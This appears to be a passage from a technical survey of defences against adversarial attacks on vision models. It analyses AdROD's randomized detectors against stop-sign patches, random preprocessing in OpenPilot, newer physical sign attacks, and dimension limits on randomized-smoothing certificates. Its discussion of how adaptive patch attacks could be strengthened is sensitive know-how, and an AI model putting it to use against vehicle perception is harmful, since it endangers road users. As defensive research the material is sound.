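AdROD uses $r=4$, so for a layer of 512 by 512 weights the hypernetwork produces 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. A standard hypernetwork for YOLO-small needs 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself, while AdROD's has about 10 million.

The same random vector also determines how AdROD shuffles the image's pixels. AdROD divides the image into 4×4-pixel blocks and rearranges the pixels within every block in the same order, with a different order for each colour channel. Each generated detector trains on images shuffled in its own order, so it learns to detect objects in them. The training uses only ordinary photographs and penalises generated detectors whose weights are too similar.

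Wu and colleagues tested the two components on photographs of stop signs with adversarial patches. They had optimised the patches against the undefended detector, using an attack called SysAdv. The system counted a sign as found if any of the ten detectors found it. The attack succeeded if the sign was missed, mislabelled or badly located. The last column gives *mean average precision* (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

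| Version | Attack success rate | mAP without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Pixel shuffle, detector not trained for it | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Random weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Pixel shuffle only, with training | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

The two components reinforce each other. With both in place, the attack success rate was below the roughly 43% expected if each had reduced it by the same proportion with or without the other.

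A block of 16 pixels can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, but as with random resizing and padding, that number matters less than how much the attack changes from one order to another. A 4×4 block of a single colour looks the same after every shuffle, so shuffling would barely alter a patch made of large plain areas. Wu and colleagues tested a patch with a smooth texture, which succeeded on 37.5% of images without a defence and 15.3% with AdROD. AdROD removed 59% of its successes, compared with 73% for the ordinary patch. The smooth patch was weaker than the ordinary one without a defence, but nobody had optimised it to survive the shuffle.

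### From ten answers to one

A defence against hiding attacks can accept a single detection instead of requiring a majority vote. Suppose a patch hides the sign from 60% of the possible detectors. A majority vote over many of them would miss the sign, but the probability that ten independently drawn detectors all miss it is only $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Much of AdROD's protection may therefore come from combining detectors rather than from keeping the draws secret. The ablations can't separate the two effects, because the attacker knew nothing of the defence and a fixed set of ten detectors might have done as well.

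The generous rule also keeps every false detection that any of the ten detectors makes, which is one reason mAP falls to 42.4%. AdROD-I, the always-on version, uses disagreement between the detectors to filter these out. When a patch hides a sign from only some detectors, their scores at that spot vary widely, while ordinary false detections tend to appear more consistently. AdROD-I keeps all detections with a confidence of at least 50%. Below that, it keeps only those at the ten positions where the detectors disagree most. It then merges these detections with the original detector's output on the unshuffled image. This restores mAP to 54.1%, two points below the undefended detector, and the attack success rate stays at 19.5%.

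Running ten detectors is slow. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, YOLO-small processes 66.9 frames a second and AdROD-I processes 5.4. AdROD-I therefore takes about 185 milliseconds per frame, which misses the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues cite for driving.

The on-demand version, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and tracks each object it finds. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates random detectors one at a time until one of them finds the object again. This barely slows the system when there is no attack, and it averages 13.9 frames a second under attack. Based on the reported running times, that average corresponds to three to four extra detectors per frame. A patch that fooled more of the random detectors would also slow the system down, to about 5 frames a second if all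 ten had to run.

AdROD-II can't recover a sign that the original detector never detected. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is hard to hide an object continuously from the moment it comes into view. They suggest running the random detectors from time to time as a fallback.

### Patches on real signs

For an outdoor test, Wu and colleagues printed a SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, where the camera couldn't resolve the pattern. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% within 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the average attack success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. These averages appear to include the first eight metres, where the patch didn't work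 even without a defence.

A third-party vehicle security challenge gave less favourable results. The organisers recorded a car approaching at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, in which the sign looked smaller, and released the recordings afterwards. Wu and colleagues had prepared two patches, optimised at different image resolutions:

| Resolution used to optimise the patch | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
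|---|---|---|---|
| 1280×1280 | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| 640×640 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

The defence still removed more than half of the attack's successes, but even with the defence on, the patch hid the sign in between a fifth and a third of the frames. The samples also look small, since the rates in the upper row match counts out of 29 frames and those in the lower row match counts out of 32. At 10 frames a second and 20 km/h, that would be a single approach of 16 to 18 metres for each patch. With so few frames, each rate would have a standard error of at least seven percentage points, and more if results in neighbouring frames are correlated.

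Adversarial training is the natural alternative to AdROD because it adds no computation when the detector runs. On photographs of stop signs, a detector trained against stop-sign patches limited SysAdv to a 19.0% success rate, slightly better than AdROD-I's 19.5%. But against the same detector, a rectangular patch hid people in 67.6% of images and a fixed-position patch hid cars in 61.4%, compared with 17.2% and 24.7% against AdROD-I. The best argument for AdROD is therefore that the defender doesn't have to anticipate which objects an attacker will try to hide.

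### Attackers who know AdROD

All the patches so far came from attacks on the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues also designed patches to attack AdROD-I. At each step of the search, the attacker builds several *surrogate* detectors from the parts of AdROD they have, shuffles the patched image for each, and lowers the average detection score over the surrogates and the original detector. This is EOT over the defender's random draws. The table gives attack success rates on photographs of stop signs.

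| What the attacker has | Surrogates per step | Against the undefended detector | Against AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0 | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| The same, and past generated weights | 2 | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| The same, and past generated weights | 10 | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| Original detector and hypernetwork | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Original detector and hypernetwork | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
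| All of these | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| All of these | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD withstands attackers who know the defence, based on the worst result, 25.7%. They say attacks using ten surrogates succeeded less often because it is harder to find one patch that fools more models.

That explanation is doubtful for an attacker who has the hypernetwork. Such an attacker can make new surrogates at every step, so two and ten surrogates are both samples from the same distribution of detectors. Using ten cuts the variance of the gradient to a fifth, and a search that ran long enough should do at least as well with them. But going from two surrogates to ten lowered success against AdROD-I from 25.7% to 15.3%, and against the undefended detector, which isn't random, from 62.1% to 22.2%. Part of the second drop may simply reflect how the detectors are weighted. If they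 all count equally, the undefended detector makes up a third of the average with two surrogates but only an eleventh with ten. This can't explain why the patch also did worse against AdROD-I, the system it was designed to fool.

All three attacks with ten surrogates succeeded less often than the patch made without any, which succeeds 19.5% of the time. An attacker who knows everything could still print that patch, which also suggests that the search had not converged. The 25.7% figure is therefore the best result of a weak search, not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

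Wu and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for disagreement among the surrogates, because AdROD-I uses disagreement to find hidden objects. The penalty made the patches less effective at every strength tested, so an attacker would leave it out.

Better attacks on random defences exist. Sitawarin and colleagues broke a strong random defence mainly by making the gradients less noisy, and Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that averaging over models can miss changes that fool most of them. The tests of AdROD included nothing like either method. The adaptive patches were also pasted into photographs and tested only against AdROD-I. The low rates in the outdoor test therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

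### Many frames of one sign

When someone resubmits a picture to an upload filter, each fresh draw gives the attacker another chance. With a patch that hides a stop sign, repetition works in the defender's favour, because a car can stop if it detects the sign in only some of the frames. Suppose that the car has to detect the sign in at least three of ten frames, and that the chance of detection in each frame is $p$, independent of the others. The car then confirms the sign with probability

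$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

For $p=30\%$, this is 62%. A patch that wins in 70% of frames would therefore lose more often than not.

The same formula shows when it helps to make a new draw for every frame. Compare this with a moving target defence that draws one model for each car and keeps it, and suppose that a model either detects the sign in every frame or never does:

| Share of draws that detect the sign | New draw for every frame | One draw per car |
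|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 30% | 62% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% |

New draws help once the share reaches about 13%. Below that, they make a car slightly less likely to stop, because they spread the few successes too far apart.

The chance of confirming a sign also depends on the confirmation rule. In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues required three detections within a short time, two of them in consecutive frames. With ten frames and a detection probability of $p=30\%$ per frame, the consecutive-frame requirement lowers the chance of confirmation from 62% to 46%.

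Detections can be correlated across frames even when the random numbers are independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. If the distance and light help the patch work in one frame, they probably do in the next. Suppose $p$ is 60% in half of all approaches and zero in the other half. The average is still 30%, but the car now confirms the sign in only 49% of approaches, and extra frames can't raise that above 50%.

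The randomly drawn detectors may also share weaknesses. Wu and colleagues applied AdROD to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, and tested it on the outdoor recordings. AdROD-I's attack success rate was 9.0% with two generated detectors, 9.8% with three and 9.0% with four. If the detectors failed independently and one detection were enough, going from two to four would have lowered the rate from 9.0% to about 0.8%. AdROD-I combines its detectors in a more complicated way, so the comparison is imperfect, but the nearly constant rate suggests that some frames fool nearly all of them. AdROD-II's rate did fall, from 13.7% with two detectors to 7.1% with four.

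In the simulator, the combined system did well against a SysAdv patch designed without regard to the defence. The undefended car missed more and more stops as its speed rose. With AdROD-I, it missed none at 20 to 40 km/h, even when the detector ran at only five frames a second, close to its real speed on the Jetson computer. AdROD-II missed a few stops at 40 km/h, and more when the detector ran at 5 to 10 frames a second. At that car speed and those frame rates, the car travels more than a metre between frames, which leaves little time to track the sign, notice that it has vanished and recover it.

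### Random preprocessing in a driving system

A less demanding option is to transform the image at random and leave the detector unchanged. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The attacks changed that car's pixels separately in each video frame, which gave them more freedom than a printed patch has. The random defence resized or padded each frame, or added noise to it.

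Against Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the defence reduced the average error at close range from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. The full results do not show the large success that this reduction suggests. The table gives the average difference from the system's estimate on the clean video. A positive number means that the car ahead seems further away than it should.

| True distance | Auto-PGD, no defence | Auto-PGD, random defence | Random noise, no defence | Random noise, random defence |
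|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 34.45 m | 5.04 m | 0.30 m | 4.51 m |
| 20–40 m | 8.43 m | −0.20 m | 0.01 m | −0.21 m |
| 40–60 m | 8.11 m | −11.56 m | 0.03 m | −11.44 m |
| 60–80 m | 8.49 m | −21.25 m | 0.14 m | −24.18 m |

With the defence, the errors are almost the same for a strong attack as for harmless noise, so most of the remaining error comes from the defence itself. The pattern of errors suggests the random changes destroy much of the information about distance. If we take the middle of each range as the true distance, cars at 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres appear to be at about 15, 30, 39 and 46 metres. A system that always answered "about 30 metres" would also resist attacks but would be useless for driving. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in classifiers, where a defence could look robust because it made more mistakes without any attack.

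The results for stop signs are mixed. Random preprocessing raised mAP from 70.5% to 83.0% under random noise and from 72.7% to 75.6% under a single gradient step. It lowered mAP from 95.1% to 93.4% under Auto-PGD and from 89.0% to 87.4% under the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. The last two attacks did little damage even without the defence, so there was little for it to repair. Chen and colleagues report no attack that took the random preprocessing into account, so even the favourable figures are little evidence of how the defence would perform against a white-box attacker.

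### Newer physical attacks

Designers of physical attacks sometimes test them against random defences too, usually in less detail. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, made a printed patch that stays harmless until someone shines coloured light on it or puts a traffic cone beside it. They optimised it with EOT over changes in colour and intensity. Random preprocessing, random dropping of network units, smoothing, compression and adversarial training lowered its success on the detector YOLOv5 by 0 to 23%. *SwitchPatch* calls these tests simple and gives no separate figure for each defence, but the range suggests that none of these methods, random or not, comes close to stopping the patch.

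Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, use an image generator to design pictures that look like advertisements or street art to people but that a detector identifies as road signs. Strong Gaussian noise stopped some of these attacks, but they judged the defence unfit for real use because one successful attack can be enough to cause an accident.

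Their results also suggest that the assumption of poor transfer between models holds for some attacks but not others. An older attack called SIB fooled the detector it was made for in 98.6% of simulated cases and most others in less than 5%. The new pictures, made with a single detector, fooled eight detectors in 82.7% of cases on average. In road tests with two commercial vehicles, they succeeded in 97% of drives past the sign. A moving target defence should work well against an attack like SIB, but it may do little against patterns that most detectors misread in the same way. The generated detectors in AdROD also shuffle their input, so ordinary detectors are only a rough guide to how they would respond.

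Repetition and lenient rules help an attacker who is trying to create false signs. If a picture passes for a stop sign in 30% of frames, the three-in-ten rule confirms it 62% of the time. If each of ten detectors independently reports a false sign 10% of the time, a system that accepts any single report will accept a false sign in 65% of frames. AdROD-I's filter could make this worse, because it is designed to keep uncertain detections on which the detectors disagree. Wu and colleagues claim only to defend against attacks that hide real objects, and say that stopping false objects would need further checks, such as whether a sign makes sense where it appears.

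## Why noise-based guarantees weaken as the input grows

A smoothing certificate covers every change up to a certain $\ell_2$ length. Most tests of image classifiers, however, limit how far each value may move, which is a limit in $\ell_\infty$. An attacker who moves all $d$ values by $\epsilon$ makes a change of length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so a certified radius $R$ covers every change of up to $\epsilon$ per value only if

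$$\epsilon < \frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and 99% of the votes, $R$ is about 1.16. The table converts this radius and shows what a guarantee against changes of 8 brightness levels would require.

| Dataset | $d$ | Change per value that $R=1.16$ covers | $R$ needed for 8/255 | Least σ for that $R$, 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.3/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

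Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a noise level of $\sigma=3.2$ is more than three times the difference between black and white. Even with that much noise, only a unanimous vote would be enough. On ImageNet, $R=1.16$ is too small to cover a change of one brightness level, the smallest possible step, in every value, though it does cover a one-level change in 87,000 of them.

The guarantee weakens much less for short inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the conversion to network traffic records, where $\sqrt d$ is about 4 to 5. A change of 0.05 per feature has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.19 to 0.26, which is still more than the paper's certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15.

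Other norms lie between these two. For an exponent $q\ge2$, the $\ell_q$ norm is $(\sum_i|v_i|^q)^{1/q}$, which is the Euclidean length at $q=2$ and approaches the largest absolute entry as $q$ grows. A guarantee within $\ell_2$ radius $R$ implies one within $\ell_q$ radius $R/d^{1/2-1/q}$. At $q=4$ the divisor is 7.4 for CIFAR-10 and 19.7 for ImageNet.

The conversion from an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ to an $\ell_\infty$ radius $R/\sqrt d$ is tight if the noise is Gaussian and only the vote share $p$ is known. In the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary, and an attack that raises every input value equally removes the majority at exactly $\epsilon=R/\sqrt d$. A better $\ell_\infty$ guarantee would need different noise or more knowledge of the base classifier.

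Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees in other norms. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) treat this as an open problem. Two other groups worked on it at the same time, and all three reached discouraging answers.

### Independent noise of any shape

Suppose the defender adds independent noise to each of the input's $d$ values, drawn from a single distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and can choose the shape of that distribution. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of such distributions, the largest $\ell_q$ radius one can certify falls at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/q}$ when $q>2$. Gaussian noise already achieves this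 rate. The theorem applies to certificates that use only the probabilities of the two most frequent labels.

The proof uses the sum $S$ of the $d$ noise values. Its mean is 0, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt d$ because the variances of independent values add. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ raises the sum by $\epsilon d$.

Now take a base classifier that returns the label $A$ whenever the sum is below a cutoff, and set the cutoff so that $A$ gets a share $p$ of the votes. By the central limit theorem, $S$ is close to normal when $d$ is large, whatever the shape of the noise on each value. The cutoff is therefore close to $\sigma\sqrt d\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the attack ends the majority for $A$ at about

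$$\epsilon d=\sigma\sqrt d\,\Phi^{-1}(p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \epsilon=\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d}.$$

Gaussian noise gives this radius after the conversion. Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps, because the attacker can spread the perturbation over all the input values, and the sum of many independent noise values has much the same distribution whatever noise is used.

One can also avoid the assumption that $d$ is large. A one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality limits how far out the cutoff can lie, and for any continuous noise of this kind with finite variance it gives

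$$\epsilon\le\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right).$$

At $p=0.99$ the bracket is about 11, compared with 2.33 in the Gaussian formula. So at this vote share the best possible noise shape could beat Gaussian noise by a factor of less than five, and the $\sqrt d$ would remain.

Later results for particular families of noise are consistent with this. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives the certified radius for a family it calls exponential standard Gaussian. As $d$ grows, the formula converges to the ordinary Gaussian one.

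### How much noise most pixels need

Assuming independent noise is restrictive, since a defender could add noise that is correlated between pixels. Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, but require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than a share $\tau$ of the votes.

The argument uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of points. If the guarantee holds for every base classifier, then no allowed attack can shift the noise distribution by more than $\tau$ in total variation distance. Otherwise, some set of points would lose more than $\tau$ of its probability under the attack, and one could use that set to build a base classifier with a lead above $\tau$ before the attack and no lead after it.

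The rest of the proof shows that noise which barely reacts to such shifts has to be very spread out:

1. Take noise on a line, and suppose that a shift by $a$ changes no probability by more than $\tau$. Then no interval of length $a$ can hold more than $\tau$ of the noise, so the noise must extend over a range of roughly $a/\tau$.
2. In $d$ dimensions, consider attacks that raise or lower every value by $\epsilon$. Each has length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. When $d$ is a power of two, there are $d$ such patterns at right angles to one another. For four values they are $(+,+,+,+)$, $(+,-,+,-)$, $(+,+,-,-)$ and $(+,-,-,+)$.
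3. Along each of these directions, the noise must spread over a range of order $\epsilon\sqrt d/\tau$. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up to order $\epsilon^2d^2/\tau^2$, which averages $\epsilon^2d/\tau^2$ per value.
4. Set aside the value with the most noise and apply the argument to the remaining ones. Repeating this until 1% of the values are left gives a lower bound for the other 99%.

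For a general $\ell_q$ limit with $q>2$, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the values must be at least of the order

$$\epsilon^2\,d^{\,1-2/q}\,\frac{1-\tau}{\tau^2}.$$

For $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the noise variance must grow in proportion to $d$, so the standard deviation must grow with $\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise meets this requirement to within a factor that doesn't depend on $d$. Blum and colleagues therefore consider dividing the certified radius by $\sqrt d$ almost the best random smoothing can do.

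The theorem's constants were not optimised, so its lower bound on the required noise may be loose. For changes of 8/255 on ImageNet and $\tau=0.5$, the explicit bound requires an average noise level of about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian noise needs a $\sigma$ of about 18 to give that guarantee. The theorem establishes how the required noise grows with the input size, but it does not rule out a suitable noise distribution about 30 times weaker than the Gaussian.

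A poor choice of noise can be far worse than Gaussian. Blum and colleagues also work out the case where each value gets uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$. A shift of $\epsilon$ in every value then moves the distribution by a total variation distance of

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2r}\Big)^d.$$

To keep this distance at 0.5 for changes of 8/255, uniform noise needs a standard deviation of about 40 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,000 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise needs about 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and about 9 on ImageNet.

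They also say the noise on each value must be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. This is misleading because their inequality requires a minimum tail probability only at some threshold, and Gaussian noise satisfies it if $\sigma$ grows with $\sqrt d$.

The abstract draws the stronger conclusion that the required noise will eventually dominate the useful information in the image. That would follow if images could tolerate only a fixed amount of noise per value, but the theorem doesn't establish this limit.

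### Noise that must keep images distinguishable

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also object that needing a lot of noise is only indirect evidence of a limit, because it doesn't show that the classifier becomes useless. Their own theorem includes a condition on usefulness.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* first looks for the best noise for each norm. The ideal noise has surfaces of equal density shaped like a *Wulff crystal*, a concept from the physics of how crystals minimise surface energy. For $\ell_1$, which adds up the absolute changes, this shape is a cube. At an $\ell_1$ radius of 4, uniform noise over a cube certified 25% of ImageNet images, compared with 14% for the earlier Laplace noise. For $\ell_\infty$, the crystal is too complicated to sample from easily, but a sphere comes close to it in high dimension. In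 the paper's tests, spherically symmetric noise gave better $\ell_\infty$ certificates than cubical noise, and no spherical alternative beat the Gaussian in $\ell_2$.

Their impossibility theorem lets the noise depend on the input in any way, so that each input $x$ has its own distribution of noisy copies. It sets two conditions:

- If any base classifier gives a label at least a share $\tfrac12+s$ at $x$, the label must keep at least half the votes at every input within a distance $\epsilon$.
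- For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, there must be some base classifier whose vote shares on them differ by at least $a$.

The second condition rules out noise so strong that every input looks the same. If $s$ is below a fixed fraction of $a$, then $\epsilon$ can't exceed a constant times $1/\sqrt d$ in $\ell_\infty$, or a constant times $1/d^{1/2-1/q}$ in $\ell_q$ for $q>2$. For $q\le2$, the theorem allows a radius that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. The theorem covers two-class problems, but it also applies to certificates for many classes because they compare labels in pairs.

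The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and compares distances on the two sides. Take $d$ steps, each of which turns a different value from black to white. In $\ell_\infty$, each step has length 1, and so does the sum of all $d$ steps with any choice of signs. Between distributions, however, small steps of equal size combined with random signs typically add up to a distance that grows with $\sqrt d$. The *cotype* of a space measures this difference. Because of it, no map can keep every single-value step detectable and also keep the combined step small. If the noise leaves one changed pixel detectable, a much smaller change to all the pixels must have a large effect.

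The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is easy to accept in $\ell_2$ but strict in $\ell_\infty$. In $\ell_\infty$, two images that differ only in one value, black in the first and white in the second, are at a distance of 1, and the noise has to leave them distinguishable. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, such a pixel can shift the vote share by up to 68 percentage points, but with $\sigma=3.2$ it can shift it by only 12. Raising $\sigma$ in proportion to $\sqrt d$ therefore eventually violates the condition. However, a classifier of photographs does not need to detect a change in one pixel, since images of a cat and a dog differ in thousands of values.

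### An ℓ2 limit and a formula without $d$

The Gaussian formula $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ doesn't contain $d$, so the $\ell_2$ certificate seems safe from all this. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), nevertheless proved that $\ell_2$ certificates also suffer from high dimension. They assume only that the noise is continuous and that $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates their limit as

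$$R<\frac{5}{\sqrt d}\;\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p}{1-5\cdot10^{-7}}\right),$$

where $\Psi(r)$ is the probability that the whole noise vector has length less than $r$.

Wu and colleagues build the worst-case classifier from sectors of a ball, but a flat boundary gives the same bound. The argument uses a ball around the input, with its radius $r$ chosen so that the ball holds very slightly more than a share $p$ of the noisy copies. In high dimension, a vector is almost at right angles to a direction picked at random. For a noise vector of length at most $r$, the component in that direction exceeds $5r/\sqrt d$ less than five times in ten million. Therefore, in at least one direction, nearly all the noise in the ball has a component below $5r/\sqrt d$.

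Suppose the base classifier returns $A$ below a cutoff in that direction, with the cutoff chosen to give $A$ its share $p$ of the votes. The cutoff is then at most $5r/\sqrt d$ from the input. Because the noise is symmetric, an attacker who moves the input to the cutoff leaves $A$ with half of the votes, so $A$ loses its majority.

The conflict with the Gaussian formula is only apparent. A Gaussian noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\Psi^{-1}$ is also about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The two factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel and leave a limit of roughly $5\sigma$. The radius shrinks as $d$ grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Wu and colleagues fix it in a figure on their poster by setting $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$. The table compares the two cases for $p=0.999$.

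| What stays fixed | Gaussian radius, $d=3{,}072$ | Limit, $d=3{,}072$ | Gaussian radius, $d=150{,}528$ | Limit, $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per value, $\sigma=0.5$ | 1.55 | 2.60 | 1.55 | 2.51 |
| Total noise length, about 1 | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.0080 | 0.013 |

For noise whose length varies little, the theorem limits the $\ell_2$ radius to about five times the typical noise per value. This rules out any symmetric noise that would certify large radii while barely disturbing each pixel. It doesn't mean that Gaussian certificates in $\ell_2$ get worse on larger images. According to the abstract of *Completing the Picture*, training with noise can relieve some of the limitations in practice. This is presumably because a network trained this way stays accurate with more noise on each value.

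For spherically symmetric noise, Wu and colleagues extend the limit to other norms by replacing $\sqrt d$ with $d^{1-1/q}$. In $\ell_\infty$ the limit is $5/d$ times the noise length, or about $5\sigma/\sqrt d$ for Gaussian noise, which is consistent with the other theorems.

### More pixels of the same picture

The guarantee in $\ell_\infty$ therefore weakens as $d$ grows if $\sigma$ stays fixed. However, Cohen and colleagues argue in an appendix that $\sigma$ can rise with resolution. They show a picture of a hummingbird at high and low resolution, both with noise of $\sigma=0.5$, and the bird is easy to recognise only at high resolution.

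Averaging lets a classifier tolerate more noise on larger images. Suppose a base classifier works on images of $k\times k$ pixels with noise level $\sigma$, and the same pictures now come at $2k\times2k$. A preprocessing step can replace each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. The average of four independent noise values has half the standard deviation of one, so if the large image has noise of $2\sigma$, the classifier receives a small image with noise of $\sigma$, as before, and every vote share stays the same.

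The new $\ell_2$ radius is $2\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)=2R$. There are four times as many values, so $\sqrt d$ has doubled too, and the radius in $\ell_\infty$ is

$$\frac{2R}{\sqrt{4d}}=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

The guarantee is no weaker, because although an attacker has four times as many values to change, changing each by at most $\epsilon$ still changes each average by at most $\epsilon$.

Needing noise of $\sigma=3.2$ does not always make an image hard to certify. Suppose a 32×32 picture is enlarged to 224×224 by repeating each pixel 49 times. Averaging over 7×7 blocks then reduces the noise from 3.2 to 0.46, the level a CIFAR-10 classifier needs for the same guarantee of 8/255. The enlarged picture is therefore as easy to certify as the original, although it has as many values as an ImageNet photograph.

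The argument depends on what the extra pixels contain. Averaging 2×2 blocks is harmless when all four pixels repeat the same information, but it destroys any detail that distinguishes them. If the label depends on the fine markings of a bird or a small symbol on a sign, a classifier that averages away this detail will be wrong more often, so the defender must keep the noise low enough to preserve it. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) shows that, for some noise levels, smoothing reduces the range of classifiers that can be realised, which may be why accuracy on ordinary images drops.

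A simple model separates the two cases. Suppose that two classes differ in only $k$ of the $d$ values, where each of the $k$ values is $+b$ for the first class and $-b$ for the second. The base classifier adds up these $k$ values and goes by the sign. Its boundary is at a distance of $b\sqrt k$ from every input. Because the classifier is linear, this is also the certified radius, provided $\sigma$ is large enough for the number of votes. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives

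$$\epsilon=b\sqrt{\frac kd}.$$

When the evidence for the label covers the whole picture, $k$ grows with $d$ and the guarantee keeps its size. The guarantee shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ when the added pixels are irrelevant to the label, because $k$ then stays the same. Pixels that add new evidence need not weaken the guarantee either, as long as that evidence is about as strong per pixel as the old. The guarantee weakens when the label depends on a small part of a large input, or on differences much fainter than the rest of the picture.

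### Tests at several input sizes

Blum and colleagues resized CIFAR-10 images to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side and scaled $\sigma$ in proportion, to 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. They also scaled the size of the attacks used in training. After conversion to $\ell_\infty$, the certified accuracy curves looked similar at all three sizes.

They present this as support for their theorem, in which the radius is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt d$. The result supports the upsampling argument at least as well. They doubled the noise on an image with four times as many values, and the networks performed about as well as before, so the guarantee did not shrink. However, a resized CIFAR-10 picture contains no new detail, so this is the easy case.

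Kumar and colleagues ran tests with images of 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side and also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes much more than the number of pixels, but it shows what happens with real photographs. The original method of Cohen and colleagues gives these certified accuracies, with $\sigma=0.5$ for CIFAR-10 and the best listed noise level for ImageNet:

| Allowed change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
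|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ length 0.5 | 41.4% | 49% |
| $\ell_2$ length 1.0 | 21.8% | 37% |
| About 2 brightness levels per value | 41.4% | 12% |

The last row uses $\ell_2$ radii of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, which correspond to 2.3 and 2.0 levels. ImageNet does much worse than CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$ but better in $\ell_2$, even though its networks must choose among a thousand classes instead of ten.

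Larger images evidently tolerate larger changes, but not in proportion to $\sqrt d$. By interpolation between the listed radii, the ImageNet network matches the two CIFAR-10 accuracies at radii of roughly 0.8 and 1.8. These are 1.6 to 1.8 times the CIFAR-10 radii, whereas keeping the same $\ell_\infty$ guarantee would require a factor of 7. Part of the shortfall must come from the harder task rather than the number of pixels, so these figures don't show how much of it is due to fine detail. The listed results also stop at $\sigma=1$, well below the 3.5 that would correspond to $\sigma=0.5$ on an image one-seventh as wide.

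For $\ell_1$, theory allows a certified radius that stays constant as the input grows. With the uniform noise of Yang and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius 2 was nearly the same on ImageNet (42%) as on CIFAR-10 (43%).

On images as small as CIFAR-10's, smoothing remained competitive even in $\ell_\infty$. Blum and colleagues combined it with a form of adversarial training and certified 62.6% of the images against changes of up to 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on unattacked images. An earlier combination of smoothing and adversarial training had reached 60.8%, and the best method without smoothing in their comparison reached 54.0%. There was little room for a larger radius, though, because with $\sigma=0.12$ and 100,000 votes, even a unanimous vote certifies only 2.1/255.

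### A limit on proof

For a given vote share $p$, the proofs of all four theorems construct a worst-case base classifier that has this share but fails under a small attack. So $p$ alone can't justify a larger radius. The proofs leave open whether the defender's network resembles the constructed classifier, and whether anyone can find an attack just outside the certified radius.

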